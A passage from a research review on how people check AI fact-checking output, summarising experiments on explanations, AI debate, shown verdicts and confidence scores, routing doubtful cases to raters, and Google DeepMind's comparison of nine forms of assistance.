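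Explanations also raised people's trust in the system that had filled in the table, although its entries were equally accurate for all groups. People who saw explanations rated their trust in the system at 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.3 for those who saw passages and 4.1 for those who saw the full article. They didn't trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article.

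### Evidence one click away

A larger experiment found less harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Everyone could open two pieces of evidence on the same screen. One group got no explanation, a second got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Each person saw eight claims, and the verdict was wrong for four of them.

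Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used wrong verdicts 36% of the time with no explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the certainty. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the researchers chose a sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one.

There are a few possible reasons why this result is more encouraging than the other two:

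- Everyone saw the verdict, so the comparison measures only what the explanation added to it. In the study by Si and colleagues, people with explanations saw a verdict and people with passages didn't.
- The explanations quoted specific parts of the evidence, which made it easier to compare the two.
- "Do more research" is an easy choice for someone who is unsure. People who must call a claim true or false don't have it.

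People also read more of the evidence than in most earlier work. In the studies Warren and colleagues reviewed, only about 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. Here, 64% opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, probably because they didn't have to leave the page. Explanations made people less likely to do so. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People who trusted the system more also relied less on the evidence. If the evidence had been longer or harder to understand, reading less of it might have led to more mistakes.

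The researchers originally asked people to judge whether each claim was true. In test sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Because the study was about how people use AI, the researchers changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim. The behavior in the test sessions suggests that short, relevant evidence and enough time can be sufficient for raters to judge independently.

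### Debate and strong prior beliefs

On a contested subject, raters may believe whichever argument fits what they already think. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether a debate between two AI advisers helps in this situation. They screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed specific claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

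Judges gave an initial answer, had three rounds of conversation in which they could ask questions, and then gave a final answer. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, which the researchers call consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions of about 11 minutes each.

| Accuracy before and after | Single adviser | Debate |
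|---|---|---|
| All judges | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Skeptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. Its advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptical judges, though the latter was not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues emphasize this contrast, but their test of whether the advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

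Debate's advantage among mainstream judges came almost entirely from their keeping correct answers. With either format, they corrected a wrong initial answer in about 15% of all sessions. But they abandoned a correct one in 23% of sessions with the single adviser and only 9% of debates, where an opposing debater gave them a reason to keep it. When the single adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept it only 39.5% of the time, while skeptical judges did so 61% of the time.

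Among judges who started out wrong and at least 70% confident, 33% switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% after talking to the single adviser, though this difference may be due to chance. Judges also remained overconfident. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 with the single adviser. Lower scores are better, but a judge who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

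The judges' general views may also have mattered little for these claims. Skeptical judges started out only 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream ones, so the claims may not have involved the beliefs that the screening measured. The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat the single adviser by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

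The bigger limitation is that the single adviser was wrong half the time. A model that chooses its own answer would normally do much better. Judges' accuracy, calculated from the session counts, was about 84% when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong, close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found with written explanations. At these rates, judges would have been more accurate with a single adviser than with the debates if the adviser had been right more than about 70% of the time. Recchia and colleagues make the same objection to debate research in general. They know of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with a leading model that simply argued for its own answer.

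### Debate with a verdict attached

In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which two teams of GPT-4o agents debate a claim using evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of other agents decides who won. The panel's verdict was correct for 78% of 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had examined in early 2025.

The researchers recruited 200 people and showed half of them only claims the system had judged correctly, and the other half only claims it had judged incorrectly. Within each half, groups of 25 saw the claim alone, the debate with its verdict, the Snopes article, or both the debate and the article. All participants knew that some explanations might come from AI and be unreliable, and all could earn a bonus for accuracy.

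| | False claims, AI right | False claims, AI wrong | True claims, AI right | True claims, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 63.6% | 59.6% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| Debate and verdict | 80.4% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 52.0% |
| Snopes article | 85.6% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 68.0% | 92.4% | 75.6% |

Debates with a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by about 17 points for both true and false claims. Even people who had the Snopes article did worse when the debate contradicted it. The Snopes scores need some caution because the study used Snopes's verdicts as the correct answers, so the article always contained the right answer.

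Weighting the table's results by how often the system was right about each kind of claim gives overall rates. People who saw only the claim would catch 63% of false claims and wrongly reject 32% of true ones. With the debate, they would catch 73% and wrongly reject 26%. The debate is one of the few aids that appear to have improved both rates. But adding it to the Snopes article would change almost nothing, because the help from right verdicts and the harm from wrong ones nearly cancel out. People would catch 84% of false claims instead of 85%, and wrongly reject 12% of true ones instead of 13%.

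Afterward, people judged ten new claims without help. Those who had seen debates were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who had seen only claims. This is a better result than in most studies of what people learn from AI assistance. But the researchers tested only people whose debates had all reached the right verdict, so the result doesn't show what people would learn from a system that is sometimes wrong.

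In this study, reading both sides didn't protect people from a wrong verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people saw two opposing texts and no overall verdict, and their accuracy on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong was slightly higher than with no help. The verdict may explain the difference, though the two studies also differ in their claims, models and argument length.

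## Showing raters the model's verdict

A developer can show raters only the model's conclusion, such as "not supported" or "80% likely to be true". This is easy to produce and quick to read, but it gives raters no reasoning to check. Google DeepMind has also tested verdicts combined with reasoning and confidence levels, but the experiments in this section show people little more than a label, a number or a suggested answer.

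### Checking citations with GPT-4o's label in view

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets shared tasks for builders of search systems. One task in 2024 was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system finds passages and writes an answer that cites them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of checking the citations in answers from 45 systems.

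The questions, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships", came from Bing's search logs. NIST-trained assessors read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, which was typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. They chose "full support" if the passage backed everything in the sentence, "partial support" if it backed only some of it, and "no support" if it backed none of it.

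For 22 questions, assessors worked from scratch. For another 14, they also saw the label that GPT-4o had chosen, without any explanation.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels collected | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| One step apart | 37% | 20% |
| "Full" against "no" support | 7% | 8% |
| Cohen's kappa (calculated) | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The lower rows come from the full breakdown in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, the shorter conference paper by Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025). All the extra agreement came from cases where the assessor's label and GPT-4o's would otherwise have been one step apart. When GPT-4o's label was "partial support", assessors chose the same label 33% of the time without seeing it and 59% of the time when they could see it. But when GPT-4o's label was "full support", assessors chose "no support"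 13% of the time in both conditions. Assessors were clearly not approving every label, and seeing the label seems to have mattered most when the choice was close.

### Help or anchoring

Higher agreement could mean that the label helped assessors notice things they would have missed. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked text in the middle or at the end of a passage. One answer included the claim that Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage contained this claim, but the assessor chose "no support". GPT-4o's label, "full support", was correct, and seeing it might have led the assessor to reread the passage.

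It could also mean that the label anchored them. Another answer stated that Swift had dated 17-year-old Taylor Lautner when she was 20. The assessor correctly chose "full support", while GPT-4o chose "partial support". An assessor who saw GPT-4o's label might have assumed they had missed something and changed their correct label to a wrong one.

Either change would count as one more agreement with GPT-4o, so the rise from 56% to 72% doesn't show which was more common. The label may not explain the whole rise, because the two conditions covered different questions. There were thousands of labels but only 36 questions, and GPT-4o's choices may have been easier to dispute on some than on others.

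Anchoring does happen in other labeling tasks. Schroeder and colleagues had separate groups of crowd workers label the same texts, some with GPT-4's suggested themes and some without. Workers who saw the suggestions shifted strongly toward them. They also felt more confident, but took 66 to 79 seconds per text, compared with 54 seconds for workers without suggestions. Part of that difference may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

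A smaller trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) did find that showing the model's labels saved time. Two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they kept the labels visible for the next 160 texts. The agreement figures could not show whether that was a good decision.

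### What an independent judge found

Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the cases where an assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. This independent judge worked from scratch.

| Independent judge's label matched | Assessor worked from scratch | Assessor saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. It also somewhat supports the idea that the label helped. Agreement with GPT-4o was 16 points higher when assessors saw the label. If these extra agreements were typical of the cases where people working from scratch disagree with GPT-4o, about 8 of the 16 points came from assessors moving to the label that the independent judge would have chosen. About 5 came from assessors moving away from that label, and 3 from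 assessors exchanging one label that the judge would have rejected for another. On this rough estimate, the label did more good than harm but still led assessors into a fair number of mistakes.

The table also gives weak evidence that assessors anchored on GPT-4o's label. When assessors who saw the label disagreed with it, the independent judge sided with them 37% of the time, compared with 31% for assessors working from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference should have been much larger if assessors had accepted the label when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. They seem to have deferred to it almost as readily when they were right as when they were wrong.

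The check is inconclusive because it covered only cases where the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. An assessor who copies a wrong label from GPT-4o agrees with it, so the independent judge never sees the case. To find such cases, someone would have to recheck a sample of the agreements from both conditions, preferably on the same questions. The independent judge's labels also aren't ground truth. The judge chose "full support" for half of the disputed cases, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% of them, so they may have had different standards.

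Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) gave their own judgment before they saw the model's output. The output sometimes included details they had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. Schemmer and colleagues also collected people's judgments before showing them the model's output, so that they could tell good changes of mind from bad ones.

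Assessors may not need to see the model's label if the purpose is to rank systems. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. Thakur and colleagues ranked systems by how well their citations supported their sentences. Tau between the assessors' ranking and GPT-4o's was 0.88 when assessors judged without seeing GPT-4o's label and 0.79 when they saw it. The rankings agreed less with the label shown, although the individual labels agreed more, perhaps because those rankings used 14 questions instead of 22 and were noisier. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists only two ways of checking support for the 2025 task, by assessors alone and by a model alone.

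### Fact-checking with a stated probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a large online experiment with gold labels, which make it possible to measure whether people become more accurate when they see a model's verdict. The August 2026 version also estimates what would happen with a newer model.

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of the statements were. GPT-4o, working without internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers asked it "True or False", followed by the statement, and recorded how likely it was to answer "true" rather than "false". They then grouped statements with similar scores and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. This calibrated the probabilities, so that about 80% of the statements labeled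 80% were true, for example. Participants learned during training that the probabilities were calibrated.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The screen showed the statement, GPT-4o's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search, and a slider for the participant's own estimate. An answer above 50% counted as "true". People could use any source, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. After each statement they saw the right answer, which raters rarely see in ordinary work.

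The raters were right 73.5% of the time. Always following GPT-4o would have given 73.3% accuracy, but the raters and the model did well on different statements. When GPT-4o put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, following it was no better than guessing, while the raters were 62% accurate. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, the raters did worse than they would have by copying it. At 81%, for example, they were right about 79% of the time.

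### When to automate and when to assist

The researchers used these results to design policies for dividing the work between GPT-4o and people. They tested five policies in September 2024 with 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | People, who know only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| Assist on everything | People, who see GPT-4o's probability | 72.3% |
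| Assist with three levels | People, who see 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| Automate confident cases | GPT-4o when it is confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| Automate and assist | GPT-4o when it is confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Seeing GPT-4o's probability made people about 3.5 points more accurate, but they were still a point less accurate than GPT-4o alone. The best policy used GPT-4o's verdict when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and sent the other 45% or so of statements to people. Showing people the probability for those statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, so almost all of the policy's benefit came from choosing whether GPT-4o or a person judged each statement.

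Showing participants one of three levels worked as well as showing them exact probabilities. A rough verdict such as "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" may therefore work nearly as well, although participants in this experiment always saw a number.

These policies are designed to maximize overall accuracy, which may not suit a developer who employs raters to find a model's errors. About one in ten statements given a 90% probability of being true is false, and raters would not review these errors if GPT-4o decided every confident case.

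### Less effort and too little weight on the AI

Agarwal and colleagues found that people respond too little to the AI's predictions. People who saw GPT-4o's probability also had whatever they knew or looked up, so if they had used the probability properly, they would have been at least as accurate as GPT-4o. The researchers calculate that at least 7.7% of these people's wrong answers were due to combining GPT-4o's probability badly with their own information.

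They also found that people put in less effort when the AI is confident. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. In the second stage, the researchers compared people who saw the probability with people who didn't.

| GPT-4o's probability | Change in use of outside sources | Change in time per statement |
|---|---|---|
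| Below 25% | −7.4 points | −4.4 seconds |
| 25% to 75% | −2.9 points | −1.0 seconds |
| Above 75% | −10.6 points | −7.0 seconds |

People can trust the AI enough to search less and still respond too little to its verdict, because they decide how hard to look before they decide what to make of the evidence. Someone might see a probability of 85% from GPT-4o, do a hasty search, find a page that seems to contradict the statement, and confidently answer "false". This person relied on GPT-4o to decide how much to search, then gave too much weight to what the search turned up.

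The loss of effort did little harm on average. The researchers estimate that people's own evidence would have pointed to the right answer only 0.1 points less often, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the drop was 2.7 points when GPT-4o gave a statement less than a 25% chance of being true. Most of these statements were false, so people searched less carefully on the kind of statement a fact-checker most needs to catch, though they still had GPT-4o's low probability as a warning.

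Lost effort can do more harm in other jobs. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, in which recruiters made so much less effort with a more precise AI that overall accuracy was higher with a less precise one. In Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment, the information in the AI's probability outweighed the lost effort, so hiding the probability would not have helped.

### Why overconfidence gets the blame

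People may respond too little to an AI because they underrate it or because they overrate their own evidence, and their final answers can look the same in both cases. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues took people who didn't see GPT-4o's probability for each statement and compared their answers with the truth. They used this comparison to estimate how strong people's own evidence was, then worked out how much weight people gave to each source when they had both.

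A simplified version of their estimate uses log-odds. The odds are the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds of final belief = 0.8 × log-odds from the AI + 1.6 × log-odds from own evidence

Both weights should be 1 if the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common. People therefore gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much.

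Suppose GPT-4o puts the probability that a statement is true at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and a person's own search suggests odds of 2 to 1 that it is false. Combining the two correctly gives odds of 3 to 2 that it is true, or 60%. With the weights above, the person ends up at 44% and answers "false". Correcting only the weight on their own evidence would bring them to 55%, so they would answer "true", while correcting only the weight on the AI would leave them just below 50%.

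In the researchers' more flexible model, correcting people's overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their tendency to undervalue AI would raise it by 0.1. Perfect use of both sources would raise it by 2.2 points. The raw answers also show overconfidence: 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. People remained overconfident even though they learned the right answer after each statement.

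This explanation is plausible but depends on strong assumptions, for example that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. The researchers also did not preregister the analysis. The explanation may not apply to professionals. In earlier work by Agarwal, Moehring and others, radiologists gave an AI's prediction a weight of only 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.87. They judged their own evidence fairly well but badly underrated the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice. Professional raters might resemble either group.

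A wrong verdict can still do harm. People can give a model too little weight on average and still accept many of its wrong verdicts, as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

One remedy would be to exaggerate the AI's confidence, for example by showing 100% when the real probability is 80%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the real probabilities.

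### The same people with a stronger model

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Agarwal and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, its answers matched the gold labels 86.4% of the time. The researchers estimated the results with human raters, without running new sessions, by assuming that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o.

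On this estimate, people who saw Sol's probabilities and made every decision themselves would be 83.0% accurate, 3.4 points worse than Sol alone. With GPT-4o, the same arrangement had been only about one point less accurate than the model alone. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would be less than half a point more accurate than Sol alone.

Sol is probably more accurate than these figures suggest. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the gold label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%. A rater who relies on a quick search would then need very good evidence before overruling Sol.

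### Who misses the AI's errors

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues gives some idea of who accepts a wrong suggestion. Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten suggested figures against company tables. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of table.

The researchers randomly varied whether people who rejected a suggested figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of people would earn a £0.75 bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

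Requiring people to enter the right figure made them accept more wrong suggestions but reject fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, a difference that was no longer significant after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore mainly made people more reluctant to object. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on how people treated later ones.

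Attitudes toward AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more skeptical half caught more of the wrong suggestions and rejected more of the correct ones, but they were more accurate overall. This pattern remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain it. People who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who favored AI, which suggests that an ordinary pool of crowd workers may accept too many suggestions.

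The type of error made the biggest difference. People caught 82% of suggestions with mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of those with figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't know the rules won't catch such an error just by being more suspicious.

This task is fairly close to checking whether a source supports a claim, because the table was on the screen and each question had a definite answer. It is less like judging whether an open-ended answer is true, where a rater may have to find sources and decide which to trust. The AI's figure was itself the claim people had to judge, whereas in the other two studies people received a second opinion on a claim from elsewhere. Because everyone saw a suggestion, the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made without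 one.

### What a verdict does to error detection

A bare verdict tends to raise agreement with the model, and a confident one reduces the effort people put into checking. The effect of verdicts on error detection is less certain, because the TREC study had no gold labels and the emissions study had no unaided group.

In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, people who saw GPT-4o's probability were 73.5% accurate and called 69.6% of the statements true, when about 65.4% really were. These figures imply that they wrongly rejected about 17% of the true statements and missed about 44% of the false ones, even though the probability was calibrated, they had a search link and they were paid for accuracy. Seeing the probability raised overall accuracy compared with no AI, but the accuracy figures don't show how much of that gain came from catching more false statements and how much from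 rejecting fewer true ones.

A developer who already has the model's verdict gains little from a rater who copies it. The verdict may be more useful for choosing which items raters should check, with it hidden from them until they have answered. The developer should also include a random sample of items with confident verdicts, because otherwise nobody would find the model's confident mistakes.

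## Google DeepMind's comparison of nine forms of assistance

The experiments described so far each compared a few aids, using different claims and models, so it is hard to tell which parts of an aid help raters and which mislead them. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one fact-checking model and showed different parts of its output to separate groups of raters. Some saw only search results, some also saw quotes, and others saw the model's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The researchers were mainly interested in sentences the model was unsure about, because a developer would most want people to check those.

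In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given while the work was under way, Bridgers (2024) described the design as a kind of sandwich, with the AI better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than experts. The hope is that raters and AI together can get close to the experts.

### The sentences and the checker

The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Jain and colleagues used single sentences because good gold labels are easier to collect for a sentence than for a whole answer. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and the researchers dropped any sentence that at least one fact-checker thought needed no checking. Raters also saw the rest of the answer, which they often needed. For example, the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" came from an answer about why some lakes are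 green.

The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for material that supported or contradicted each claim, and kept searching until it had enough.
3. It picked out the most relevant quotes, which had to match the search results word for word.
4. It explained whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotes.
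5. It rated each claim and then the sentence, which passed only if every claim did.

WebGPT and GopherCite chose the evidence for their own answers. In Google DeepMind's comparison, a separate model chose the evidence and also looked for contrary evidence, which is roughly what the teams behind those two systems had recommended.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence. A program discarded the runs that broke the formatting rules, which left about 33. The AI's verdict was the most common rating among these, and its confidence was the share of them that gave that rating. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" and the confidence was 61%.

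Raters saw the output of only one run, the one that a reward model scored highest among those that had reached the majority verdict. So when the majority verdict was wrong, the quotes raters saw came from a run that had reached the wrong verdict, even if they never saw the verdict itself.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In the first round, 475 people recruited through Prolific rated the sentences without help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. The raters could therefore do little to improve the AI's accuracy on the whole set.

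The raters were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues therefore used confidence-based routing, which they call hybridization. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the set. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant gain over the AI alone.

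Routing worked here because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were not equally hard for people. If people had struggled with the same sentences, giving them those sentences to judge would not have helped.

Based on the published percentages, the AI disagreed with the gold label on about 236 sentences, of which about 111 were among the 280 that people rated. The AI was confident about the other 125 or so, so routing would not send them to raters. Even perfect raters could therefore raise overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Some of those 125 may be mistakes in the gold labels, as in the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

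### What each group saw

The second round had ten separate groups of raters, with no one in more than one group. One group worked without help, and each of the other nine saw a different form of assistance. The researchers recruited a new unaided group and ran it at the same time as the others because raters might have improved since the first round. The groups rated 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or less, but the main comparison uses only the 280 that routing had sent to people.

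The nine forms were:

- search queries and results, with links and short excerpts
- the same search results plus the quotes that the checker had selected
- six combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence
- a debate, in which raters saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate

The tutorial told raters in the aided groups that the assistant made mistakes and that they should use it critically. The box on the screen was labeled experimental, with a caution that its contents could mislead, and each verdict carried a note that it could be wrong.

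### Accuracy when the AI was right and wrong

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71–73% | about 62–65% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | about 88% | about 43% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | about 69% | about 85% | about 46% |
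| Overall verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 77% | about 53% |
| Three other forms: the overall verdict alone, and two without any verdict | about 68–70% | about 76–82% | about 53–57% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 58% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the regression results that Jain and colleagues report, and could be off by a few percentage points. For example, unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, which is odds of 1.60 to 1. The regression coefficient for quotes, reasoning and verdicts is −0.768, which multiplies those odds by 0.46 to give 0.74 to 1, or an estimated accuracy of 43%. Raters' accuracy when the AI was right can then be calculated from their overall accuracy.

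One figure caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3% instead of 67.3%. The split shows that the lower number is correct:

0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%

This matters because the higher number would shrink the benefit of quotes from six points to four.

Search results with quotes were the only aid that significantly raised overall accuracy. When the AI was right, they raised accuracy by eight points. When it was wrong, raters with quotes did slightly better than unaided raters, but the difference could have been due to chance. Si and colleagues had also found that passages did not make people less accurate than they were without help, but DeepMind's comparison was a harder test because the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences.

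Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts, without a confidence score, had the largest effects in both directions. Raters' accuracy rose by about 16 points when the AI was right and fell by about 19 when it was wrong. These effects nearly canceled out, so the overall accuracy of 69.8% doesn't show how much this aid changed raters' judgments.

Search results alone changed little, perhaps because raters could already search for themselves. If so, the aid was useful because the checker had read through the results and quoted the relevant sentences. This explanation is tentative because the difference between search results with and without quotes was not statistically significant.

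### Can raters be warned by low confidence?

In the DeepMind experiment, showing raters how unsure the model was reduced their over-reliance on it only slightly, if at all. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this did reduce over-reliance.

The AI's confidence was 62% or less for all 280 sentences, so every score shown to raters was low. The score appeared on the screen in words and as a rounded percentage, and raters were told that it was roughly the chance that the AI's rating was right. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the score along with the reasoning and verdicts were still only about 46% accurate, compared with 43% for those who saw the reasoning and verdicts without the score. Both groups did much worse than unaided raters, who were 61.5% accurate.

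Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance in three groups, all of which saw the overall verdict with additional information. They conclude that raters tend to over-rely on a verdict when it comes with reasoning or a confidence score. The coefficients only weakly support this distinction. The verdict with a confidence score had a coefficient of −0.356, which just reached significance, while the worst coefficient among the three forms that did not reach significance was −0.343. A bare verdict, or reasoning without one, may do nearly as much harm as a verdict with a confidence score.

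The reasoning also conveys the conclusion when the verdict is left out. In the paper's sample output about strawberries, the reasoning ends by stating that the fruit is considered a good source of vitamin C, so a rater can easily infer that the verdict is "accurate".

### How firm is the result for quotes?

The improvement from quotes has a p-value of 0.023, but quotes were one of nine aids compared against the same unaided group. If the nine comparisons were independent and none of the aids had any effect, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. A standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. The evidence for over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts is much stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

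Quotes were also not clearly better than most other aids. They beat the debate and the verdict with confidence, but their 3.5-point lead over quotes with reasoning and verdicts could be due to chance.

The appendix includes a study of bonus pay that serves as a partial replication. New groups of raters could double their hourly pay if they gave at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

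| Accuracy on the 280 sentences | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 72.4% |

With the bonus, quotes added 3.5 points instead of 6, and the difference was no longer significant. This doesn't contradict the main experiment, but it suggests that 6 points may be an overestimate. The aided groups with a bonus also worked a week later than the unaided group.

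The money made no measurable difference to any group, including a third that saw quotes, reasoning and verdicts. Jain and colleagues had expected it to help, since earlier research found that people over-rely less when more money depends on being right. The raters may already have been trying, or the 80% target may have been too high for many of them on sentences this hard.

The scoring may also have favored some aids. A rater who chose "can't confidently assess" was marked wrong, so an aid could raise accuracy just by making raters more willing to commit to an answer. The published accuracy figures don't separate missed errors from false alarms. That distinction matters particularly for quotes, which may have made raters more inclined to object, as passages did in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons and colleagues' study of extracted data.

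### The best aid depends on the sentences

Quotes beat reasoning with verdicts on the 280 sentences largely because the AI was so often wrong about them. Let p be the share of sentences on which the AI is right. Using the figures in the table, reasoning with verdicts gives higher accuracy than quotes when

0.88p + 0.43(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.64(1 − p)

which works out at p above roughly 70%. The experiments by Si and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues gave similar thresholds, of about 70% and 74%, for explanations against passages. All three are rough, but it is striking that they are so close.

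On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. If raters behaved the same way on these sentences, they would be about 82% accurate with reasoning and verdicts and 77% with quotes. A developer who had tested aids on ordinary sentences would probably have picked the fuller aid. But the AI alone would be more accurate than either group, so there would be no reason to ask the raters. Jain and colleagues saw this pattern on sentences where the AI was more confident. Some of the fuller aids did better than quotes, and the AI did better than any of the aided raters.

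Probably the most useful idea in the study is to test each aid on the cases people will actually judge. If a developer uses people only where the AI is unsure, the aid has to be tested on those cases, because the best aid there may not be the best overall. The researchers also tried varying the aid with the AI's confidence, so that raters saw quotes on some sentences and a fuller output on others. This did not improve on giving raters one kind of aid for all the sentences routed to them.

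### Why the debate did poorly

Raters who saw the debate were 64.9% accurate, the lowest of any group, though not significantly below the unaided raters. They showed no significant over-reliance on the AI, but they did ignore good advice, since they were right only about 69% of the time when the AI's verdict was correct. Debate did much better in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

The two formats had little in common. Rahman's judges could question the debaters, while the DeepMind raters got two finished reports side by side. The researchers had not trained the checker to argue for a given side. They took the best-scoring run that had reached each verdict, so neither report was written in response to the other.

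The debate also showed raters twice as much text as the next longest aid. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have stopped reading it, which would explain why they neither over-relied on it nor benefited from it. The result is stronger evidence about this version of debate than about debate in general.

### Testing the 91.3%

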